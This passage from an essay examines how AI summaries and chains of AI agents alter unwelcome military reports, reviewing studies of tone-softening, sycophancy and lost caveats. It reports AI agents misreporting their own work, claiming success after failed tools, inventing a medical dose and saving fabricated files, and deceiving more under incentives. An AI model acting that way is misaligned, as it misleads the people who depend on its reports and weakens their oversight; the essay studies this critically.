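| *Lying to Ourselves*, 2015 | In the first report | Senior officers denied the problem | Lost |
| British reporting, Iraq, 2003–04 | In how leaders interpreted incidents | Yes, as separate incidents | Unwelcome |
| Afghanistan assessments | Between commanders and policymakers | Commanders did; policymakers often did not | Lost to policymakers |
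| CENTCOM, 2014–15 | In analysts' drafts and in their leaders' edits | Partly, through other agencies | Some of each |
| Siversk and Kupiansk, 2024–25 | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

The same information can be unwelcome to a reader at one level and lost to a reader at the next. McCone knew what was in the 1963 draft estimate, but an official who received only the April version did not. The CNA study describes the same pattern in Afghanistan, where commanders saw the doubts but policymakers received the optimism.

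The sorting suggests that faster or more complete reporting would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. If advisers' own words had gone straight to Washington in 1963, Wheeler could not have said that he had received no reports of soldiers abusing villagers. In the 1967 dispute, however, Rostow warned President Johnson that the press might "latch on to previous underestimate" of enemy strength, so the White House already knew that the old number had been too low.

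## What one AI summary does to unfavorable content

Even when asked only for a summary, AI often softens the tone of a text, much as CENTCOM's editor did by changing "flee" to "leave". *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 political news articles with 41,331 AI summaries of them. About 35 percent of the negative articles received summaries that were more neutral than the original, while about 9 percent of the neutral articles received more negative ones.

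The articles came from 15 US news outlets across the political spectrum. In February and March 2026, the researchers ran each article through the summary tools built into the Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers. They used each browser's default request and began a new conversation every time, so the software could not infer a reader's opinions from earlier exchanges.

A program trained on millions of news posts then labeled each article and summary as negative or not. It looked for wording that expressed emotions such as sadness or disgust, and for insults, sarcasm and harsh criticism. The language model GPT-5.2 separately rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. The researchers checked these labels against a human annotator's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

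| Measure | Toned down in the summary | Added by the summary | Agreement with the human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% of negative articles | 8.8% of neutral articles | 85% |
| Anger | 56.1% of articles expressing anger | 2.3% of articles without it | 80% |
| Fear | 21.2% of articles expressing fear | 11.7% of articles without it | 74% |

Some of these changes are probably labeling errors, since the program's negativity labels differed from the annotator's in 15 percent of cases. But the sample had about as many negative articles as neutral ones, so random errors would not produce nearly four times as many summaries that moved toward neutral as away from it.

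The browsers differed most on anger. Edge toned it down in 73 percent of the articles that expressed it, and Comet in 42 percent. An army that switched AI suppliers could therefore change the tone of its reports without intending to.

The pattern for fear was different, and the researchers read some of the summaries that had become darker to find out why. Many had dropped the background and qualifications that softened a threat in the article. One article opened with the news that a fire was under control, then explained how it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out. Similarly, a summary could turn Company B's "Doubt we hold past noon" into "Company B expects to lose the ridge by noon", which is worse than what its commander reported.

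Articles about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were more likely to lose their negativity than the audit's miscellaneous articles. But summaries of Middle East articles added fear about as often as they reduced it. Spot reports are much terser than news articles and contain little anger to remove. If military summaries change tone in the same way, the effect will probably be largest in free-text assessments, where commanders write about their doubts.

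### What the accuracy score leaves out

Xia and colleagues also tested whether the summaries were true to the articles. A model split each summary into sentences, and GPT-5.5 compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The other 14.7 percent contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. GPT-5.5 agreed with human judgments on 94 percent of the 880 sentences the researchers checked.

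This score covers only the statements that appear in a summary, so it can't detect a missing fact. Suppose Company B's commander radios, "I've asked for ammunition three times since six and nobody has sent a damned thing. Machine guns are at 20 percent. I doubt we hold past noon." The invented summaries below treat the three unfavorable facts in that message very differently.

| Summary | Tone | Sentences supported | Unfavorable facts kept |
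|---|---|---|---|
| "Three ammunition requests since 0600 unanswered. Machine guns at 20 percent. Commander doubts company can hold past noon." | Calm | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| "Company B is on the ridge. It has requested ammunition." | Calm | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| "Company B faces a growing crisis on the ridge." | Alarming | Arguably 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

The first two summaries would get the same marks for tone and accuracy, although the second leaves out everything that makes the request urgent. For the same reason, the audit's 82.8 percent doesn't measure how much unfavorable content survives. To measure that, researchers would have to list the unfavorable facts in each article and check whether the summary includes them, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with medical abstracts.

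Making a report calmer can still remove useful information. Xia and colleagues note that a journalist's emphasis and emotion may show how urgent an event is. Similarly, if a company commander who never raises his voice starts swearing over the radio, battalion can infer that the situation is urgent. But a headquarters may also dismiss an angry report as complaining, and a calm version with all three facts might get ammunition moving sooner.

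A commander's own voice also helps a reader judge how far to trust a report. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who contributed to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on how language models make writing more uniform. Dehghani warned that this uniformity "washes away signals about who the author is". A brigade commander who knows that one battalion's reports always sound cheerful cannot correct for it if a model has rewritten every battalion's report in the same even prose.

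The researchers also checked a sample of 880 summary sentences by hand and found 163 that the source article contradicted or did not support. The most common error, in 51 of the 163, was a mistake about who had said or done what. Often the summary had combined statements about two people and applied both to each person. If Company A is holding and Company B is short of ammunition, a model could report that both companies are holding but short of ammunition. A commander would still learn of the shortage but might send half the trucks to the wrong company.

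Nine of the 90 summaries in the sample, or one in ten, had one sentence with a claim that had no basis in the article.

The researchers also had to discard hundreds of Chrome summaries, including 484 from the first round of collection, that looked normal even though a human-verification test had blocked the page. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be a plausible summary of a report that never arrived. That would be worse than no summary, because staff who received nothing would at least have a reason to call the unit.

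### Praise fades too

The browser summaries toned down praise as well as criticism, whereas a model that favored good news would leave praise alone. They made 41 percent of the articles favorable to Republicans more neutral, but only 23 percent of the articles hostile to Republicans. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 35 and 33 percent.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles closely and suggested a reason for the difference. Favorable coverage often relied on flattering wording and one-sided quotations, which a summary easily loses. Hostile coverage more often made specific criticisms, which tended to survive. The sample is small, but it suggests that commanders should put bad news in specific terms, such as "machine guns at 20 percent," which a summary is probably more likely to keep than a worried tone.

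Summaries of product reviews show a similar pattern. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The most common change in tone was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by three of the models and 21 percent by the fourth. Changes from negative to neutral occurred in 3 to 7 percent. These are shares of all the review summaries, so the models may have muted praise more often than criticism only because the reviews contained more praise.

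In the interviews, 9 to 13 percent of summaries turned negative content neutral, and 7 to 9 percent turned neutral content negative. No more than about 2 percent of summaries in either set turned negative content positive. But the study used GPT-3.5 and three small open models, which are far less capable than the ones armed forces can now use, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

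The same study found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end. That is a risk for Company B's report, because the commander's doubt comes last. The researchers tested one remedy, summarizing the beginning, middle and end separately with equal space for each.

They also tried making the model less likely to use words with negative associations. That could help if summaries come out too negative, but in a military chain of command it would make the software itself soften bad news.

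In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied rewriting instead of summarizing, which is closer to what happens when a model turns a commander's rough notes into a first report. They asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments. The English texts became less positive in tone on average. The model they examined most closely made 335 texts clearly more negative and 211 clearly more positive. Since the originals were mildly positive on average, Huber and Niklaus concluded that the model mostly moved them toward neutral. A set of short German texts became much more positive, so an army shouldn't assume that a model tested in English treats other languages the same way.

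Two reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewritten texts 79 percent of the time. But the model did not fix weak reasoning. For example, it kept an unexplained claim that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car into driving down stairs. A model that polishes a company's report could likewise make a doubtful claim more convincing without testing it.

Some AI summaries also make events seem worse than a human writer would. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models. It classed a summary as framed if its emphasis, omissions or wording pushed the reader toward one interpretation. Larger models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, often framed the news more than the human-written summaries did. In one example, the human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water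 buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The model's summary began "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal" and never named the animals. Like the third summary of Company B's message, it was more alarming and less informative.

The benchmark does not record whether framing made the news look better or worse, and most of its models are old. But it does compare models with human writers. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues compared summaries only with the original articles, so it cannot show whether a staff officer would have toned down the news less than the software did.

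### How a summary can bend toward its reader

The browser audit tested what models do when the reader has expressed no opinion. At a headquarters, the reader will often have expressed one. A commander might type, "I think the ridge will hold. What are the companies reporting?" Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want, could then lead the model to say first that Company B is still defending and leave out the doubt about noon.

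Researchers have used "sycophancy" for several kinds of behavior. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of models that agreed with false claims, endorsed users' actions in personal conflicts, supported their political views, or failed to question their framing of a situation. The commander's request is closest to the last case. The question already suggests which facts matter, so the model can go along with it without stating anything false.

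Training on human approval can produce this behavior. Developers commonly show people two of a model's answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then adjust the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. If people prefer an answer partly because it agrees with them, the training rewards agreement along with accuracy. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the one that agrees with them more 55 times out of 100. Over many thousands of comparisons, even that small preference would consistently push the model toward agreement.

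Approval may not be the only cause. *AI Deception* (2023) describes early tests in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, but additional training by reinforcement, which rewards preferred answers, did not make them more so. It suggests that models may be imitating the way people talk to one another. Those models are now very old, but the question still matters because better raters would not remove a habit that a model had already learned from its training text.

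When an AI summary softens bad news, the cause differs from the fear that keeps a junior officer quiet. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes human flattery as deliberate and goal-directed, while a model's flattery comes from its design, data and training. A commander who promises not to punish messengers may get franker reports from officers, but the promise doesn't change how a model was built or trained. The paper also argues that a model's sycophancy is more likely than a person's to shift quickly within a single conversation. That would make it harder to discount than an officer's constant optimism.

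Sycophancy can also favor bad news. A commander who types "I'm afraid we're about to lose the ridge" might get a summary that opens with doubts about holding it and leaves out the resupply already on its way. The user may also be the person sending the report. If a company commander asks a model to write up the morning and mentions wanting to show that the company has things under control, the model may slant the report to give that impression. The corps commander would then read a slanted report without ever having expressed an opinion.

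Two experiments from 2026 measured how AI affects people's decisions, though they studied conversations and advice, not summaries. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that using AI generally made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic model made choices converge less but did not, on average, make them diverge. In a Princeton study that Defense One quotes, a popular chatbot's default answers worked like evidence confirming what people already thought, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

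The two studies had different results for accuracy, perhaps because they used different tasks, but both found that people became more confident. This is a particular concern with summaries because a commander who asks for one usually hasn't read the reports, while someone who asks for advice can compare it with what they already know. The commander may therefore become more confident with no way to notice that the doubt about noon is missing.

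### Warnings from military writers

Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that a sycophantic model in the armed forces would strengthen officers' existing biases in the short term and lead the whole organization to trust the system too much in the longer term. In an example from the Asser Institute's notice of the article (2025), a model tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. A summary could have the same effect without a false statement if it reported that the last patrol saw no civilians and left out a later message about the family.

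*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. It also notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. If a battalion inflated its rating, a model would still pass that rating on, even if it never flattered anyone.

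China's military has expressed a similar worry. In June 2026 its newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and argued that models could distort assessments to support choices commanders had already made (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, contends that China is trying to make up for its forces' lack of combat experience with AI-driven wargames and planning. If so, its officers may be less able to recognize when a model's assessment is too optimistic.

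These arguments are about what could happen, and Kwik presents his as theory. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, claims in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* that it has already happened. According to Srivatsan, AI tools in the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran produced scenarios in which Iran escalated sharply, but labeled them "low confidence" and put them in annexes, so commanders underestimated the danger.

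The mechanism is plausible and doesn't require AI, since intelligence officials also buried the key warning in their 1967 estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam. But Srivatsan reproduces no briefings or outputs from the AI systems, so readers can't tell whether the software or officers buried the scenarios. Commanders have also ignored unwelcome warnings without AI, as MacArthur did in Korea.

The writers' remedies are easier to assess than their predictions. Kwik proposes training models to challenge mistaken assumptions and training officers to avoid wording that invites agreement. He thinks the officers' training is necessary because he doubts that model design alone can ever remove sycophancy. A commander can easily follow the advice on wording by asking "What is Company B reporting?" before giving any opinion about the ridge.

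Srivatsan proposes regularly having the model argue against the commander's preferred plan. This could bring up a neglected fact. But a model told to disagree is still doing what its user wants, so its objections may be as unreliable as its agreement. An officer would have to check the objections against the original reports.

### Toward neutral, toward good news or toward the reader

The evidence is strongest for a pull toward neutral, because it comes from thousands of texts and from tools that people were using in 2026. Models also muted praise and sometimes made neutral articles darker, so the pull is not a general preference for good news. Sycophancy in summaries has a plausible cause, and there is related evidence from advice, but these studies give no figure for how much a stated opinion changes which facts a summary includes.

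A pull toward neutral still makes a serious report look milder, much as optimism would, but a commander has to correct for it differently. Suppose a model moves every unit's rating a third of the way toward 60. A company rated 30 is reported as 40, and one rated 90 is reported as 80. Subtracting 10 points restores the first rating but turns the second into 70, which is 20 points too low. A staff that knew the pattern could reverse it by multiplying each reported rating's distance from 60 by 1.5. To learn the pattern, the staff would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original reports.

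No such formula can correct for sycophancy, because the error changes with the reader. Two commanders with opposite expectations could get different accounts of the same ridge. But a staff can test for it by giving the model the same reports several times, half the time with a note that the commander expects the ridge to hold and half with a note that the commander expects it to fall. If the doubt about noon appears mostly in the second set, the commander's opinion is affecting the summaries.

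## What happens when AI agents report to other AI agents

If battalion, brigade and division each ran their own model, one model's summary of Company B's message would become the next model's source. Some civilian software already works this way, using AI agents, which are language models that can act through other programs, for example by opening files or searching the web. In a common arrangement, several agents each work on part of a task and report to a senior agent, which writes the final answer. Researchers have tested such arrangements in simulated committees, courts and offices, but not with reports from the field.

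### Claims that lose their limits

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, the test closest to staff work, which checks whether senior agents carry out the duties of their role. In one of its three tasks, an agent plays the chair of a UK parliamentary committee. It receives the written evidence from one of 120 real inquiries and writes a report with numbered conclusions. Before the agent received the evidence, the researchers rewrote one factual claim from each of two witnesses on opposite sides so that each claim included two limitations, such as a small sample, a single region or a short period. They then checked whether the report cited each claim and whether it included the limitations.

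A message from Company B could have the same structure: "As of 0700, the two platoons I can reach are holding." This claim applies only to 0700 and excludes the platoon that is out of contact. Shortening it to "Company B is holding" removes both limitations.

Across eight models, agents left both limitations out of between 20 and 65 percent of the cited claims, even though in a typical run the agent opened every file it had.

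Those percentages exclude claims the agents never cited. The agents cited 877 of 1,920 claims, and 410 of those lost both limitations, so about a quarter of all the claims reached the report with at least one limitation attached. Dropping a claim can be good judgment, because a committee report can't repeat every witness, but including it without its limitations does more harm because the reader has no reason to doubt it.

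A claim that loses a limitation becomes firmer but not always more hopeful. Xie and colleagues did not sort claims into good and bad news, but they compared the two sides of each inquiry and found no clear difference in how often witnesses' claims lost their limitations.

The researchers also ran every case with a list of the chair's duties added to the instructions, including a duty to distinguish contested evidence and uncertainty from established findings. With the list, the average share of cited claims that lost both limitations fell from 47 to 33 percent, and the agents cited more claims. The table shows these results beside those from RI-Bench's peer-review task, in which an agent could side with three vague reviewers against a specific one.

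| Model | Cited claims that lost both limitations | With duties listed | Decisions that followed the vague majority | With duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 25% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 26% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 33% | 50% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | 34% | 71% | 33% |
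| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60% | 61% | 66% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 42% | 43% | 23% |

Listing the duties did not change how often Claude Opus 5 or Qwen dropped limitations, so an instruction that works for one model may do nothing for its replacement. The software around the model can matter too. On 20 hard inquiries with the duties listed, DeepSeek's model kept at least one limitation on 7 of 26 cited claims when run in one program and on 22 of 32 in another.

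These figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often doubts would be lost at a headquarters. Another model did most of the scoring. When three people scored a sample, their majority verdict matched the model's figure of 47 percent, but their individual figures ranged from 14 to 85 percent because they disagreed about what counted as keeping a limitation in a report.

The test also covers only one handoff. If every handoff lost limitations at Claude Opus 5's rate, 33 percent of the claims that kept being cited would still have a limitation attached after five handoffs, the same share as in the platoon example. At the average loss rate of 47 percent, about 4 percent would. Later handoffs might lose fewer limitations, because a limitation in a short summary is harder to overlook than one in a long submission.

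### False facts, majorities and a second opinion

RI-Bench's court task tested whether senior agents catch errors. An agent playing a judge received the facts of a US Supreme Court case and excerpts from both sides' arguments. The researchers had changed one procedural fact in one side's excerpts, usually the lower court's decision, but left the case record correct. Only 2.9 percent of 3,832 rulings repeated the false fact. Models may have remembered some of these cases from training, but they would not have that advantage when checking a military report, such as a battalion's ammunition count.

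Most rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. The agents named and rejected the error in 9 percent of rulings, or 25 percent when their duties were listed. Claude Opus 5 did so in 53 percent, or 84 percent with duties listed. A silent correction gives the next reader the right fact but hides the sender's mistake. If brigade's model corrected a battalion's inflated figures every day without reporting the errors, division would never learn to distrust that battalion.

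The peer-review task used 118 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For each one, an agent acting as area chair, who recommends whether to accept a paper, read the paper, four reviews and the researchers' reply. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth supported it with specific points. The agents sided with the vague majority 48 percent of the time. A staff agent would face a similar choice if three staff sections predicted in stock phrases that the ridge would hold, and one intelligence officer gave detailed reasons why it wouldn't.

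The majority did not cause all of those decisions. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. Following the majority is not always a mistake. In a small pilot, two human specialists mostly judged that the three vague reviewers' side was better grounded overall than the single specific reviewer's.

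RI-Bench then added another level. An agent playing the program chair received the area chair's recommendation, along with the paper, reviews and reply, and made the final decision. It agreed with the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to decide independently and to overrule an area chair who had merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Qwen, one of eight models tested, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

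The program chair rarely disagreed with the recommendation it received. Missing information does not explain this, because the chair had all the original documents, unlike a corps officer who has only division's summary. The chair may have deferred to the recommendation, or it may have reached the same conclusion from the documents on its own. Either way, the extra level did little to correct the one below.

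A check can work better if it does not depend on the first agent's conclusion. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested a lead agent that could consult four subordinate agents, one of which gave risky advice. An independent check cut the lead agent's acceptance of unsafe claims from 63.8 to 34.9 percent. The lead agent carried out the dangerous action in 42.6 percent of cases when it accepted such a claim and in 12.2 percent when it did not.

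Changing only the model names shown beside the subordinate agents also raised the lead agent's acceptance of the risky agent's advice from 56.2 to 70.8 percent. By contrast, a commander who discounts a battalion's reports has usually seen that battalion be wrong before.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An agent that is unsure still has to write something. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent reports a doubtful choice without mentioning the doubt, and the next agent treats the choice as settled. This confidence laundering is the machine counterpart of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. The format makes it worse, because a complete sentence or a correctly filled field looks as if someone has checked it.

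Suppose a model must work out which of three bridges a garbled radio message refers to. In one case, it gives the north bridge a probability of 95 percent and the other two 3 and 2 percent. In another, the probabilities are 36, 34 and 30 percent. Its report reads "north bridge" both times. The uncertainty was about 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost as much as in a blind guess among three. The next agent may later notice that the report conflicts with other information, but it cannot tell from those two words how close the choice was.

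To see what a handoff could preserve, Shi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer general-knowledge questions 20 times each with the help of web search. They counted the model as confident on a question if its answers all meant much the same thing, and as uncertain if they varied widely. The difficulty ratings that came with the questions did not reliably predict the model's confidence, so a receiver could not assume that answers to hard questions were uncertain.

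The researchers then tested how well a receiving program could identify shaky answers. The program received each answer alone or with one of three additions: a numerical uncertainty score, a description of the doubt in words, or a signal taken from the answering model's internal activity. The internal signal worked best. In a separate comparison, passing on an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model tested.

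This is good evidence that answers hide doubt, but weaker evidence about the best remedy for an army. The researchers chose a small model because it wavered often enough to study, and a stronger one would waver less. Sending internal signals also requires access to the models' internals and compatible software at both ends. Officers can't read these signals, so they would still need a score or a sentence.

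Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, estimated uncertainty from the meaning of a model's answers and used the estimates to coordinate a hierarchy of agents. On three public tests of reasoning, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, this gave more reliable results than coordinating the agents without the estimates.

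Even honest confidence figures can leave out what the receiver needs. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of ammunition Company B's machine guns take, and another knows which type is on the truck. If both types are equally common, each agent can honestly report a 50 percent chance that the load fits. Combining the two reports still gives 50 percent, but if the agents tell each other the types, they will know whether the load fits.

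Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a version of this problem with customer orders and product specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The two Qwen models in the test had calculated their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from reporting a probability instead of the facts.

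Chu and Shen also tested whether it helps for the receiving agent to ask for what it needs. One agent held a table of service decisions and another knew which entry mattered, but messages had to be short. The Qwen models got 74 of 100 cases right when the first agent sent as much of the table as fitted, and all 100 when the second agent asked for the entry it needed. Another model, Gemma, left the question out of most of its requests and did no better. In a test with a 1,024-entry table, compressed so that all of it fitted, the larger Qwen model got only 22 of 25 cases right until the researchers gave it more room to reason. A higher headquarters may therefore learn more from one precise question about Company B's ammunition than from a long report containing every figure.

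### When agents report on their own work

The agents in RI-Bench passed on what others had written. Agents also report on their own work, such as whether they found a file or finished a count. They can report it wrongly, much as the platoons did when they ran out of time to count their supplies and sent "No change".

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call this agentic upward deception and give it a formal definition. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

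Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. The user normally sees only the report.

A study published in December 2025 tested 11 models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task contained an ordinary obstacle. A model counted as honest if it mentioned the obstacle or disclosed the real source of its answer.

| Obstacle | Behavior that counted as deceptive | Lowest and highest rate | Average |
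|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | Answered without mentioning it | 27.5–97.5% | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without mentioning it | 55–90% | 76.4% |
| The right file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 2.5–90% | 53.6% |
| The agent had no download tool | Did not mention the failed download | 30–97.5% | 72.0% |
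| The file to download did not exist | Did not mention the failure | 0–82.5% | 60.7% |

In one medical task, the agent's log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the file to download did not exist, the models on average made up a replacement in 45 percent of cases and saved it without any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically against deception, also wrote substitute files but always labeled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. However, it failed to mention a broken file reader in 62.5 percent of cases.

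The answer format strongly affected how often failures went unreported. Many tasks required a multiple-choice answer or some other fixed form. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the models, unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one, from 95 to 72.5 for another and from 87.5 to 52.5 for the third. Armies also rely on fixed formats. A supply report with a box for every item and no way to enter "could not count" may lead an agent to invent a number, as it might lead a tired lieutenant to do.

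Adding an explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything abnormal also lowered the same three models' failure rates, from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. That is a large improvement for one instruction, but a commander could hardly rely on a staff that hid even a quarter of its failures.

### Newer models and the pull of a reward

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5. It used 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, files and tools, one with routine instructions and one with an added inducement to deceive.

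| Kind of task | Deception with routine instructions | Deception with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 2.2–23.8%, average 10% | 27.1–80.6%, average 51% |
| Writing and testing software | 1.6–22.2%, average 10% | 10.7–68.1%, average 37% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 1.5–58.3%, average 31% | 47.8–99.6%, average 87% |

With routine instructions, the newer models were mostly honest about their tools. That may be progress, but the two tests used different tasks and counted deception differently, so their percentages cannot show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

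Agents that behaved well under routine instructions did not necessarily behave well under inducement. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate of bad behavior rose from 3.1 percent under routine instructions to 99.6 percent under inducement. These tasks most resemble a headquarters' running estimate, because the agent had to revise earlier records and decisions as new facts came in. Under inducement, agents often kept what they had already reported instead of correcting it.

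An inducement could be pressure (a threatened penalty), an incentive (a possible reward), an opportunity (weak checking) or a conflict between goals. In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. These results suggest that a commander who wants honest reports from an agent should remove promised rewards from its instructions before removing threats. One such reward would be a line telling the agent that complete reports earn the unit priority for resupply. Junior officers, by contrast, often stay quiet because they fear the consequences.

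Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7 percent with the incentive alone to 19.3 percent with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent. The researchers suggest that the model recognizes heavy manipulation more easily. A refusal leaves the headquarters without a report, but the staff can see that it is missing. An ordinary-sounding incentive is more dangerous because it can produce a deceptive report that looks normal.

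Deception under inducement was least common in software engineering, where it averaged 37.2 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in medicine, law and finance. This may be because programs can be run and tested on the spot. Someone can also check an ammunition count on the spot by inspecting the crates, but not a prediction about what will happen at noon.

### Is an unreported failure a deception?

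Guo and colleagues define deception by comparing an agent's report with the record. Unlike the usual meaning of the word, their definition doesn't require an intent to mislead, and they argue that a mismatch can arise without one. Training rewards answers that look complete and helpful, while a failed tool may produce only a brief error message in the middle of a long task, so the agent carries on as if the step had worked.

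Xu and colleagues define deception more narrowly, as goal-directed behavior that misrepresents the situation. They made sure the agent had the relevant facts, so ignorance could not explain a false report. Agents reported things that contradicted the information in front of them, and inducements made this more common. But the researchers too judged deception from what the agent wrote and did, so their results don't show whether anything in the model resembles an intention.

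The word "deception" fits some of the recorded cases better than others. An agent that invents a policy report, saves it under the requested file name and then quotes it as a download has created false evidence, and it is reasonable to call that deception, whatever went on inside the model. The word is harsh for an agent that could not open a file, answered correctly from general knowledge and didn't mention the problem, though the test counted both cases as upward deception.

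The two inquiries into US Central Command had the same difficulty with people, since one looked mainly for intent and the other mainly at the result. For a commander who needs to know whether the ammunition was counted, "unreported failure" is the more useful term, because staff can check for it in the agent's log without settling what the agent meant. Intent matters more to developers, because clearer error messages might fix an agent that overlooks them but would not stop one that conceals errors it has registered.

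### The telephone games of 2023 to 2025

Before these tests, researchers studied longer chains by having models rewrite one another's text, as in the game of telephone. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiments tracked a text through many handoffs, which RI-Bench does not.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues sent 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites by six models. Rude or disrespectful language disappeared almost at once. The balance of positive and negative wording changed little when the models were told to rephrase a text without altering its meaning, but the wording became more positive when they were told to take inspiration from the text or continue it. An instruction to "write an update based on these reports" leaves more room for this drift than an instruction to shorten them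 and change nothing else.

The researchers described the drift as a pull toward a fixed point, which they called an attractor. If *x*₀ is a text's starting score, *a* the attractor and *s* the share of the distance from it that remains after each stage, then the score after *k* stages is

x = a + s^k (x₀ − a)

In the earlier example, the model moves every rating a third of the way toward 60, so *s* is two-thirds. After five handoffs, a company with a true rating of 30 is reported as about 56, and one with a true rating of 90 as about 64. Recovering the true ratings would mean multiplying each reported rating's distance from 60 by about 7.6, which would also turn a one-point rounding error into an error of nearly eight points.

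Testing a single rewrite can also lead an army to choose the wrong model. In one of the experiments, Mistral's output was less toxic than a small Llama model's after the first rewrite, but by the ninth the Llama model's was much less toxic.

Facts become distorted along with tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after stone slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After fifty, the figure was still $50,000, but it was now compensation the bus had received because a rock had hit it.

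Translating through French damaged the text far less than translating through Thai, and Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Stricter instructions preserved more facts, and so did making the models' word choices less random. With randomness close to zero, accuracy on the French route dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. These results suggest that some of the loss came from settings a staff could change, though a text that has stopped changing may still contain an error from an early round.

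Few of these experiments allow a fair comparison between models and people. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' relay of medical abstracts, civilians had to halve the text at every step. The models in the telephone games had no such limit, and the committee chairs in RI-Bench condensed whole files in a single step. Comparing the human and AI loss rates would mostly measure the difference between the tasks.

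In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave a language model stories that earlier researchers had sent along chains of people. The people had tended to pass on negative information more than positive, social information more than other kinds, and details that fitted stereotypes more than those that did not. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that the model showed many of the same biases when it summarized the stories. Perez and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that models often favor negative information.

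That does not necessarily contradict the MUM effect, because the situations differ. A person retelling a story about strangers has no boss to disappoint and no blame to fear, and bad events make a story worth repeating. The model was under no such pressure either, and it kept the negative parts of the stories when nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to drop them. That is a better starting point for reporting bad news than an officer has when their next promotion depends on the reader.

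## How people change their reporting when an AI stands in between

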